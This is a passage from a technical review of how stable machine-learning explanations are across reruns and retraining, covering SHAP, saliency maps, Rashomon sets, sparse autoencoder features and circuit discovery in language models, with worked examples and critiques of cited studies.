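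Compression can cause such an error even in a simple model. Suppose a model outputs 1 for applicants with three or more late payments and 0 for everyone else. One cluster contains two people, one with no late payments and one with four, so its centre has two late payments. The model's average output for the two people is 0.5, but its output for the centre is 0. An applicant with four late payments therefore gets a score of 0.5 when compared with the two people and 1 when compared with the centre, and this error of 0.5 recurs in every run that finds the same centre.

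When SHAP covers every subset of features, as it can with the ten features of Give Me Some Credit, its scores are an average over the background rows. Explanations from different random sets of rows therefore scatter around the full-background explanation, and their spread indicates how far off one of them is likely to be. Using K-Means instead of random rows removes most of the scatter but adds a bias that does not show up in reruns.

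K-Means arguably has no such bias, because a compressed background defines a different target quantity. Hwang and colleagues accept this point and describe their distances as divergence from a reference rather than error against universally correct values. If a bank deliberately compared each applicant with 100 typical profiles, the K-Means explanation could be accurate for that comparison. But if the bank chose K-Means only to save time, it wanted the explanation for the full data, so the divergence is an error. The bank would also have to justify comparing people with profiles that may not belong to any real applicant.

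The comparisons with the reference cover only two datasets, Diabetes and Give Me Some Credit, and K-Means was further from the reference in many configurations but not all. For some neural networks, the researchers computed the reference in a separate run, and the model outputs reconstructed from the two sets of scores did not match. The largest discrepancy for the transformer was 0.216 on Give Me Some Credit, so the compressed background may not account for the whole distance from the reference. The tree models had no discrepancy beyond rounding error, which makes the decision-tree result the most convincing.

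### Reproducible results from deterministic methods

If a method has no random step, identical results help confirm that the user has the same model, input, settings and software as before, but they are not evidence that the explanations are accurate. A different result would suggest a changed file, an unrecorded setting or a numerical fault.

On Diabetes, SHAP with all rows and all subsets is reproducible because it computes its target quantity exactly. A sampled LIME explanation with a fixed seed can be just as reproducible but still contain all the error of a single draw. Reruns look the same in both cases, so an auditor has to know how the method works to tell them apart.

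Rerunning the same code also repeats any mistakes in it. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, warn that an implementation can lose properties that an explanation method has in theory. A second programmer who implements the method independently may therefore expose faults that reruns would miss.

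## Experiments that retrain the model

When a bank retrains its credit model, the explanations change too, even if the explainer has no random step. This is a fault only if a faithful explanation should have stayed the same.

### Equally good models with different explanations

Suppose the bank records each applicant's income twice, as $x_1$ from the application form and $x_2$ from a tax return, and the two figures always match. On a suitable scale, the quantity to predict is $y=x_1$. Every model of the form

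$$f_w(x)=w\,x_1+(1-w)\,x_2$$

then predicts perfectly, whatever the value of $w$. The plain gradient gives the two features scores of $w$ and $1-w$. If one training run ends at $w=1$ and the next at $w=0$, each explanation correctly names the only feature its model uses, and the two explanations have nothing in common. At $w=3$ the scores are 3 and −2, so a higher figure on the tax return counts against the applicant, although the predictions for real applicants are still the same.

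This is the Rashomon property from the impossibility theorem on retraining. It is also called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) credits the statistician Leo Breiman with pointing out its consequences for feature importance. The Rashomon set contains all the models whose loss is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best model's loss.

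Some explainers hide the effect. Conditional SHAP divides credit equally between copied features, so it gives every $f_w$ the same scores. These scores are stable across the models because they don't show which copy each model uses.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. The choice of model is arbitrary before deployment, but once the bank has used one model to refuse Alice, it has to report that model's reasons. For a researcher who wants to know what predicts repayment, a feature that matters in one model but not in an equally good one is weak evidence about the data. Retraining stability is therefore a sensible requirement when the goal is to learn about the data, but a faithful explanation of a particular model can fail it.

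### Refitting models on tabular data

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, were mainly concerned with discoveries from data. They studied global interpretations, which rank the features for a whole dataset instead of a single prediction, on 13 classification and 13 regression datasets. For each dataset they drew 100 random splits, training on 70 per cent of the records and testing on the rest. Two such training sets share about 70 per cent of their records, so a new split is a bigger change than a new seed.

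Some rankings came directly from the model, such as from the coefficients of a linear model or the splits of a random forest. Others came from post-hoc methods, including SHAP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and permutation importance, but not LIME. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the prediction error grows. For methods that explain single predictions, the researchers added up the scores over the training set.

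Their main measure, average overlap, works like rank-biased overlap but gives equal weight to the top one, the top two and so on up to the top $k$:

$$\mathrm{AO}@k=\frac1k\sum_{d=1}^{k}\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}$$

Here $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top $d$ features of the two rankings. For explanations A and B in the earlier loan example, the average overlap at $k=3$ is $(0+1+\tfrac23)/3$, or 0.56.

With $k=10$, stability was often low and varied greatly between datasets. On a DNA-sequencing dataset, permutation importance for a random forest scored over 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty scored 0.81 on gene activity in tumours but 0.22 on the DNA-sequencing data. On average, random forests and their permutation importance were the most stable, while Shapley values and the neural-network methods were the least stable. The classification networks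 were trained for only two passes through the data, so incomplete training may explain some of their instability.

The number of features also affects these scores. The top $k$ features of two random rankings of $p$ features have an expected average overlap of $(k+1)/(2p)$. For the top ten, this is 0.42 on a wine dataset with 13 features, where most methods scored around 0.9, and 0.0004 on the tumour data, which has 13,244 features. Relative to chance, the 0.81 on the tumour data is more impressive than the scores on the wine data.

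Gan and colleagues conclude that interpretations are notably less stable than predictions. This is plausible, because switching between redundant features can change a ranking without changing the predictions. But the size of the gap is hard to interpret, because the two scores use different scales. For classification, the prediction score is $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the classes that a record receives over the repeats. With two classes, the lowest possible score is 0.5, which occurs when a record receives each class half the time, whereas the interpretation score, average overlap, can fall almost to zero.

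They also found no association between a model's predictive accuracy and the stability of its interpretation. Within a dataset, the more accurate methods were generally no more stable. There were two significant exceptions, one of which arose because the neural networks were both inaccurate and unstable. Across datasets, no single method showed a significant association, but each of those tests used at most 13 datasets and could easily have missed a moderate one. Because accuracy here refers to the model's predictions, the finding doesn't show whether stable interpretations are more faithful.

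Changing the type of model can change the explanation too. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP rankings for pairs of models that made the same predictions. Of 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets, 35.4 per cent had a Spearman coefficient below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but tree-based models agreed much less with linear ones. In one illustration, XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees) and logistic regression both rate a defendant as high risk, but SHAP puts prior convictions first for one and age first for the other.

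The difference arises because a linear model's SHAP score for education depends only on education, whereas a tree can make the effect of education depend on experience. Thackshanaramana argues that if the true relationship contains such an interaction, more data will not remove the difference between the two types of model.

The companion argument, that explanations within one type converge as the amount of data grows, is less convincing. It assumes that models that make the same predictions on the data have the same SHAP scores. With the duplicated income figures, a tree that splits on $x_1$ and a tree that splits on $x_2$ make identical predictions for every real applicant, but interventional SHAP credits $x_1$ in the first tree and $x_2$ in the second.

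### Neural networks trained on the same data

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed trained each network repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, the order of the data or the dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training). The networks either classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection or checked 77,483 chest X-rays for oedema (a build-up of fluid).

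To compare two trained models, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict which of the two an explanation came from. If its accuracy is $M$, the separability of the two models is $2\,|M-0.5|$. Consistency is one minus the average separability over all pairs, so it is 1 when accuracy is at chance for every pair and 0 when the predictions are always right.

| Model | Images | Explainer | Consistency | Predictive accuracy |
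|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | SHAP | 0.94 | 94% |
| Convolutional network | Digits | SHAP | 0.07 | 99% |
| Convolutional network | Digits | Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 99% |
| ResNet18 | Digits | SHAP | 0.00 | 99% |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | SHAP | 0.33 | 76% |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 76% |

The explainer's sampling is unlikely to be the main cause, since Integrated Gradients normally has no random step and its explanations were even less consistent than SHAP's. Watson and colleagues also compared the layers of networks trained on digits with different seeds and found that the final layers were similar but the earlier ones were not. They therefore attribute the inconsistency to the training of deep networks rather than to the explainers, which fits the Rashomon effect. The support vector machine is an older kind of classifier whose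 training problem has a single best solution, so a new seed produces nearly the same model. Its high consistency is therefore not evidence that SHAP explains it more accurately.

The measure can be misleadingly low or misleadingly high. If one model always gives a certain pixel a score between 0.100 and 0.104 and another always gives it between 0.106 and 0.110, the logistic regression can identify the source every time. Consistency is then 0, although a doctor looking at the two images would see no difference. Suppose instead that one model's explanations are $(1,0)$ for half of the images and $(0,1)$ for the rest, and the other model's are the reverse. The two models disagree completely about every image, but their sets of explanations are identical, so the logistic regression does no better than chance and consistency is 1.

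Watson and colleagues also measured the explanations' infidelity, an error measure that compares the change in output an explanation implies with the change that actually occurs. Infidelity had a correlation of 0.4 with consistency. Taken at face value, this means that models with more consistent explanations had slightly less faithful ones. The evidence is weak either way, because the comparison covers only about a dozen combinations of model and explainer on two very different tasks.

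The inconsistency appears in tabular health data as well as images. In a follow-up study, *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) report consistencies of 0.02 for hospital records and 0.12 for a breast cancer dataset before they applied a remedy.

### Measures that combine stability with correct predictions

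In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) propose two measures that directly compare explanations of the same image. They divide a dataset into five parts and train five networks, each on four of the parts. For every image, they compare the explanation from the network that did not train on it with the explanations from the networks that did. They define the distance between two explanations as one minus the absolute value of Spearman's rank correlation coefficient.

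The distances go into two sets. The set $\mathcal S^{=}$ holds those where both networks classified the image correctly, and $\mathcal S^{\neq}$ those where only one did. Mean generalizability, or MeGe, uses the average distance $\bar\delta$ in the first set:

$$\mathrm{MeGe}=\frac{1}{1+\bar\delta}$$

An average distance of 0.25 gives a MeGe of 0.8. Relative consistency, or ReCo, measures how well a single threshold $\gamma$ separates the two sets:

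$$\mathrm{ReCo}=\max_\gamma\;\bigl[P(\mathcal S^{=}\mid\delta\le\gamma)+P(\mathcal S^{\neq}\mid\delta>\gamma)-1\bigr]$$

If 90 per cent of the distances below the best threshold come from $\mathcal S^{=}$ and 70 per cent of those above it come from $\mathcal S^{\neq}$, ReCo is 0.6. A method therefore scores higher when its explanations differ where the predictions do, much as Schuster and Boge's discriminant conditions require.

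Fel and colleagues consider fidelity scores insufficient because they don't reflect how good the model is. They damaged their networks by adding noise to 5, 10 or 30 per cent of the layers, or by training on data with the same percentages of wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo fell as the damage increased, but the fidelity score, which measures how well an explanation's scores match the effect of replacing pixels, hardly changed.

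That is a good reason not to trust a system on fidelity alone. It is not a defect in the fidelity score, because a faithful explanation of a damaged network should reflect the damage. MeGe and ReCo evaluate the model and the explainer together, so a low value does not show which is responsible.

Fel and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, give some support to the idea that stable methods are also more faithful. RISE, which covers random parts of an image and records the effect on the output, scored 0.67 for fidelity, 0.66 for MeGe and 0.59 for ReCo. The plain gradient scored 0.47, 0.40 and 0.20. But gradient × input had a MeGe of 0.50, and they attribute its advantage over the plain gradient to the multiplication by the input, which is the same for every network, so a method can gain stability from a component that contains no information about the model.

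The published values also don't quite fit the definitions. The distance is one minus an absolute correlation, so it cannot exceed 1. MeGe should therefore never fall below 0.5, but the published value for the plain gradient is 0.40.

Restricting the model can make its explanations more stable. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the output cannot change by more than the input does, which limits how much retrained networks can differ. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, such networks raised the ReCo of the plain gradient from 0.15 to 0.81, with accuracy similar to ordinary networks. But for Grad-CAM++, which uses the network's internal feature maps, ReCo fell from 0.49 to 0.24.

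### Medical images

Doctors may use saliency maps to locate disease, so unstable maps could matter clinically. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on two chest X-ray datasets, one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and one for pneumonia. They called agreement between maps from two separately trained networks of the same architecture "repeatability", and agreement between maps from different architectures "reproducibility". They measured agreement with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structural similarity.

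| Comparison | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, most similar maps (XRAI) | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Same architecture, least similar maps (SmoothGrad) | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Different architectures, most similar maps (XRAI) | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Different architectures, least similar maps (plain gradient; SmoothGrad) | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Two networks trained to mark the abnormality | 0.98 | 0.80 |

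The last row is a demanding standard. Networks that learn to mark an abnormality are trained on its known location, while a classifier learns only whether the abnormality is present and can reach that answer in several ways. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that explanations need not be the same across models, though they consider some robustness desirable.

XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image, was the most stable method, but it failed a test in which the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. Even after every layer was randomized, XRAI's maps resembled the original maps at least as much as the maps of two different images resembled each other. XRAI may therefore be stable across retrained networks partly because it is insensitive to the network. Grad-CAM, which also uses internal feature maps, passed this test on both datasets.

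A map can be stable under retraining without explaining the classifier. Arun and colleagues averaged the boxes that marked pneumonia in the training and validation images, and used this average as the map for every test image. It located pneumonia better than seven of the eight methods, with a score of 0.465. Only XRAI scored higher, at 0.519. Retraining the classifier would not change the average map, because the map does not depend on the classifier.

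The ranking of methods depends partly on the measure. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), which reports similar tests, used Spearman's coefficient and found that Grad-CAM's maps were the most similar across architectures.

A later study of glaucoma, *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, trained 20 networks on retinal images, five for each of four architectures, with accuracies of 87 to 97 per cent. The researchers scored each saliency map in seven sectors around the optic nerve and correlated the scores between maps. For two of the architectures, the median correlation between networks trained on different parts of the data was generally between 0 and 0.25. Across architectures, the average correlation was about 0.125. Maps from trained networks and from networks with random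 weights had correlations of up to about 0.25, so maps from two accurate networks often matched no better than maps from an accurate network and a random one.

The glaucoma study suggests that several areas of the retina may contain the same diagnostic information. If so, when a saliency method gives different maps for different networks, the maps may reflect a real difference between the networks. Researchers cannot tell this apart from noise in the saliency method using the correlations alone. They would have to test directly whether each network depends on the areas in its own map.

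### Statements that hold for every good model

If individual models give conflicting explanations, one response is to report only what all good models agree on. Fisher and colleagues formalized this set of good models, called the Rashomon set, in 2018. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, they showed that feature importance varies substantially within it. Their measure, model class reliance, is the range between the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among models in the set. In 2023, Laberge and colleagues proposed combining conflicting attributions into a partial order, which ranks one feature above another only if all the good models agree and leaves other pairs unranked. This is stricter than a majority vote across models.

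To see how both ideas work, suppose the tax figure is now only a near copy of income, $x_2=x_1+e$, where the discrepancy $e$ has a variance of 0.01. Let $x_3$ be debt, and let income and debt be independent with a variance of 1. The quantity to predict is $y=x_1-0.3x_3$, and the candidate models are

$$f_w(x)=w\,x_1+(1-w)\,x_2-0.3\,x_3$$

The error of such a model is $(1-w)e$, so its mean squared error is $0.01(1-w)^2$. The tolerance determines which values of $w$ count as good. In the table, one feature ranks above another if its weight has a larger absolute value in every good model.

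| Tolerance | Weight of income | Weight of tax figure | Weight of debt | Rankings that hold in every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.3 | Income above tax figure; income above debt |
| 0.01 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | −0.3 | None |

The larger tolerance removes every ranking, even though it is less than 1 per cent of the variance of $y$. Scoring the two income figures as a group would restore one ranking, that of income above debt, because the income weights add up to 1 in every model and debt has a weight of only −0.3.

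With the smaller tolerance, a researcher can say that every good model of this form relies on income. If the bank's own model belongs to the set, it relies on income too. This analysis has an advantage over an explanation of a single model because it supports a conclusion about both the data and the deployed model.

The partial order may leave out something an applicant needs to know. The bank's model could have $w=1.4$, so that a higher tax figure lowers the score and matters more than debt. The partial order omits this because other good models treat the tax figure differently. A creditor therefore could not take its reasons for a refusal from the partial order alone, and a feature left unranked may still be important.

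Rankings also omit the size of an effect. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) considers two linear models, with weights $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.5, 0.3)$. Measures based only on signs and ranks favour the same explanation for both, even though the features' relative importance differs.

Researchers cannot examine every good neural network, so they train a limited number and report the statements that hold in all of them. Each additional model can only remove statements from this list. Ten networks from one training procedure may all lie in a small part of the Rashomon set. Thackshanaramana's results suggest that a list based only on linear models could lose entries once tree-based models are included. Adding models also does not remove a bias that the explainer has in all of them.

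## Repeated runs on language models: features, circuits and written explanations

Feature attribution scores a model's inputs, but researchers use other kinds of explanation to study what happens inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder breaks the model's internal activity into recurring patterns, and a circuit identifies the internal connections behind one behaviour. Users can also ask the model to give its reasons in words. All of these explanations can change when someone repeats the procedure on the same trained model.

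| Explanation | What varies between runs | How researchers score sameness |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Random starting weights of the autoencoder | Similarity of matched features |
| Circuit | Example prompts and settings of the search | Overlap between the sets of connections |
| Written explanation | Random choice of words and wording of the prompt | Whether answers and stated reasons fit together |

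### Features from sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each piece of text it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number is hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated topics. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations $h$ while the language model stays fixed. It computes

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

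Training brings the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, which here means a learned pattern such as "percentage signs" rather than an input such as income. The corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction, and the directions together form a dictionary. In the common TopK design, the SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero.

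Two SAEs may learn the same features in a different order, so researchers have to match the features before comparing them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They matched the encoder and decoder weights separately, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

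On one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with different seeds shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 features, although both were trained on the same data in the same order. On the larger Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of the unshared features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

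Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should prioritise consistency between runs, because nobody can build on a finding about a feature that disappears with the next seed. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached a more encouraging score of 0.80, measured as the average absolute cosine similarity over all matched pairs. This is closer to 42 per cent than it looks, because the average can be high even when many pairs fall below the 0.7 cut-off. If 60 per cent of pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60 per cent would pass. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary and a different part of the network, and for each design they chose the settings that gave the highest consistency.

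Other counts of stable features vary even more widely. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 per cent of features were stable across seeds at $k=64$, 56 per cent at $k=128$ and almost none at $k=256$. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), only 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of features had a match, but a match required two features to be each other's nearest neighbours. This rule probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Paulo and Belrose found that changing the matching method hardly affected their results. A reproducibility figure for SAEs therefore means little without the model, the dictionary size and $k$.

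The studies also disagree about which design is most reproducible. Song and colleagues rank TopK near the top and the older ReLU design lower, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also found ReLU more stable. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs. With a similar number of active features, 81 per cent of features were stable in the ReLU design and 52 per cent in TopK. But ReLU reconstructed GPT-2's activations less accurately, capturing 83 per cent of their variance against 89 per cent for TopK.

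### Why the features differ between seeds

Too little training data is part of the reason. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For one SAE design on the model Gemma-2-2B, 2 per cent of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, 17 per cent after 25 million and 29 per cent after 50 million. The SAEs trained on small samples already reconstructed the model's activations about as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction does not show that the features have stabilised.

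These runs differed in the amount of data, not the seed. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same weights, so SAEs with different seeds might agree less.

More data reduces the variation but does not remove all of it. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training on GPT-2 from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that recurred in at most 5 per cent of runs fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

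Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because different dictionaries can describe the same activations equally well. Suppose one dictionary contains the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another contains $\tfrac13(2,2,-1)$, $\tfrac13(2,-1,2)$ and $\tfrac13(-1,2,2)$. The directions in each dictionary add up to $(1,1,1)$, so both reconstruct that activation exactly with three active features. But no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so the 0.7 rule counts no features as shared. The two dictionaries may not describe other activations equally well. If the model also produces $(1,0,0)$, the first dictionary needs only one feature to reconstruct it, while the second needs all three, one with a negative coefficient, which SAEs do not allow.

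Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that states when the data settle the matter. It assumes that each activation combines at most $k$ features and that different combinations always give different activations. With enough suitable examples, any two dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly are then the same apart from order and scale. For a dictionary of $d$ features, the number of examples that guarantees this is

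$$k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

The theorem's guarantee requires 940,800 examples for 16 features with three active at a time, and an astronomically large number for the 16,384 features of a typical SAE. Fewer examples may suffice in practice, but real SAEs also don't meet the theorem's assumption of perfect reconstruction. The theorem therefore shows that unique features are possible in principle, but not that any particular SAE has found them.

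Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence in GPT-2 that different SAEs can give equally good descriptions. The unstable features of one SAE rarely recurred individually in another, but as a group they occupied much the same region of the space of activations. The effective dimension of that region was about 60 per cent of the whole space, compared with 80 per cent for stable features. In a simulation with 100 true features, 20 lay in a single plane. Those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, because the SAEs divided the plane up differently, while the other 80 recurred in nearly every run. Gerasimov and colleagues concede that this does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

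Low agreement between runs can also understate how accurate the learned features are. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on simulated data built from 80 true features. The true features had an average similarity of 0.95 to their best matches, but the average similarity between two runs was only 0.77. The researchers' explanation is that several learned features can fit the same true feature about equally well. The scores also cover different features, since only the comparison between runs includes the 80 spare ones. When the SAEs had only 80 features for 800 true ones, the average similarity to the true features fell to 0.75 and the average between runs fell to 0.60.

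Song and colleagues conclude that agreement between runs can serve as a proxy for finding the true features. But their simulated activations were sparse sums of fixed directions, matching the assumption behind SAEs. If a language model stores some information differently, that assumption is wrong for every run, and agreement may overstate accuracy.

### Interventions on features

An intervention can test whether a feature affects the model's predictions, which a comparison of dictionaries cannot do. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18 per cent of tokens, against 0.44 per cent). Removing the unstable features still harmed prediction much less. On average, then,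 the model's predictions depend more on features that recur across seeds. But an average over ordinary text is a poor measure of how much rare features matter. A feature for legal citations, for example, may matter a great deal in legal documents but hardly affect the overall score.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the features were stable, but automatically written descriptions of them could still score highly. Without testing reproducibility, researchers relying on those scores would have missed the problem. They may not always need many seeds to spot unstable features. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, a ranking based on six statistics from a single run placed a stable feature above an unstable one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for activation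 frequency alone.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends three checks on a feature. Removing the feature should remove the concept from the model's responses (necessity), activating it alone should produce the corresponding behaviour (sufficiency), and it should affect nothing else (specificity). The review also advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features. Paulo and Belrose take a similar view, calling SAE features "pragmatically useful". Features from two dictionaries could both pass these checks. Neither dictionary would then be the only correct one, but claims about what the tested features do would still hold.

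### How circuit discovery scores connections

A language model consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. A circuit is a small set of connections between these components that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task. In the Greater-Than task, for example, the model must predict a year later than the one in the prompt.

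To measure the importance of a connection, researchers run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one that lacks the relevant information. They then replace the connection's value $m$ in the normal run with its value $m'$ from the corrupted run and record the change in an output measure $L$. This is activation patching. It takes a separate run for every connection and prompt, so researchers often use a faster approximation called attribution patching:

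$$\Delta L\approx(m'-m)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}$$

Like the plain gradient, the approximation works poorly where the output is locally flat. The variant EAP-IG reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several steps between the normal and corrupted values, much as Integrated Gradients does. The researcher averages the scores over many prompts and selects a circuit from the highest-scoring connections.

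### Circuits from resampled prompts and changed settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks. For each, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement and repeated the whole circuit search on each dataset. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) of 0.56. At that level, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14.

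Rewording the prompts gave a higher average index of 0.80, but that experiment left out one of the three tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index reaches 0.8 under resampling.

Part of this variation reflects real differences between prompts. When the researchers computed each connection's effect exactly, one prompt at a time, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. A connection can therefore matter for one prompt and not for another. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added noise. More prompts would give a more precise average, but that average may not describe any of the prompts well. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual procedure assumes,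 without testing, that each task has a single mechanism.

Changing the settings can alter circuits even more than resampling does. The table shows circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's, and overlap is the circuit's Jaccard index with one reference circuit for each task.

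| Task | Method and settings | Connections | Error | Overlap with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | EAP-IG, summed scores, mean values as replacement | 28 | 0.19 | 1 (reference) |
| Greater-Than | EAP-IG, median scores, corrupted values as replacement | 10 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Indirect object | EAP-IG, median scores, corrupted values as replacement | 6 | 0.69 | 1 (reference) |
| Indirect object | Gradient averaged over two points, corrupted values as replacement | 9 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

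The two Greater-Than circuits share only three connections, yet they reproduce the model's output about equally often. Both circuits could be valid descriptions, or the three shared connections could account for most of the matching outputs. Testing those three connections alone would help distinguish between these possibilities.

The two indirect-object circuits, which should pick out the right person in a short story, both disagree with the model on more than two-thirds of prompts, so neither describes it adequately. Another circuit for this task had only three connections and the same error of 0.69. The equal error rates may therefore mean only that none of the circuits does much.

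### Several circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data could not single out one circuit. Instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, because noise can also make circuits vary.

Non-identifiability can arise when two attention heads both copy the right name and the model outputs the larger of their two identical signals. A circuit with either head alone reproduces the output perfectly, though the two circuits share no heads. Removing either head from the full model changes nothing, so the model's dependence on the pair shows only when both are removed.

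In a separate 2025 paper, Méloux and colleagues enumerated every candidate explanation of small networks trained on logical functions. They found many different circuits with no error, and several interpretations of each circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues looked for the same effect in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words. The researchers varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits with a method that goes through the connections one at a time and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the output.

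Circuits for common and rare words looked different, but this had little effect on what they did. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency band also helped with words from other bands. In the four larger models, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99 per cent of the full circuit's performance. When the researchers swapped internal signals between bands, the signals were interchangeable. Repeated searches within a single band also gave different circuits that performed the same function. As a control, the researchers built small models that used different components for two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. These results are good evidence that differences between circuits on this task reflect redundancy rather than different mechanisms.

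*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of one model and one task, found an exception to this result. (It is not the SHAP study by Hwang and colleagues, which has a similar title.) The study varied defensible choices, such as the measure of success and the way of removing connections. The resulting circuits were more stable than random circuits of the same size (instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42). But their functions agreed hardly more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so they could not be considered different forms of one mechanism.

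How researchers test a circuit also affects how many circuits seem valid. A lenient test keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component, while a strict test keeps only the selected connections. Makou and colleagues found that the lenient test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two circuits may therefore both pass because the lenient test restores connections that neither includes.

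A reproducible circuit can also be uninformative about its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components recurred reliably but overlapped heavily across tasks. Removing a circuit hurt performance on other tasks as much as on its own, so these circuits lacked what Campbell and Fiske call discriminant validity. When circuits were made of individual neurons, removing them mainly hurt performance on their own task, but few neurons recurred across examples of that task. Both kinds of circuit passed tests of necessity, so showing that a circuit is specific to a task requires measuring an intervention's effect on other tasks too.

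One response is to report how often each connection recurs. *CIRCUS* (2026) runs the search under many settings and sorts connections into core, contingent and noise. Its author notes that the frequencies depend on which settings the researcher includes. If each search picked one of the two redundant heads above at random, each head would appear in about half the searches, so neither would count as core even though the model needs one of them.

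### Written explanations

Language models can also explain their answers in words, either afterward or beforehand in a chain of thought. Most models choose each word partly at random, so repeating a request can produce a different explanation and sometimes a different answer. Rewording the request can have the same effect. These explanations are harder to compare than lists of scores, because different words can express the same reason.

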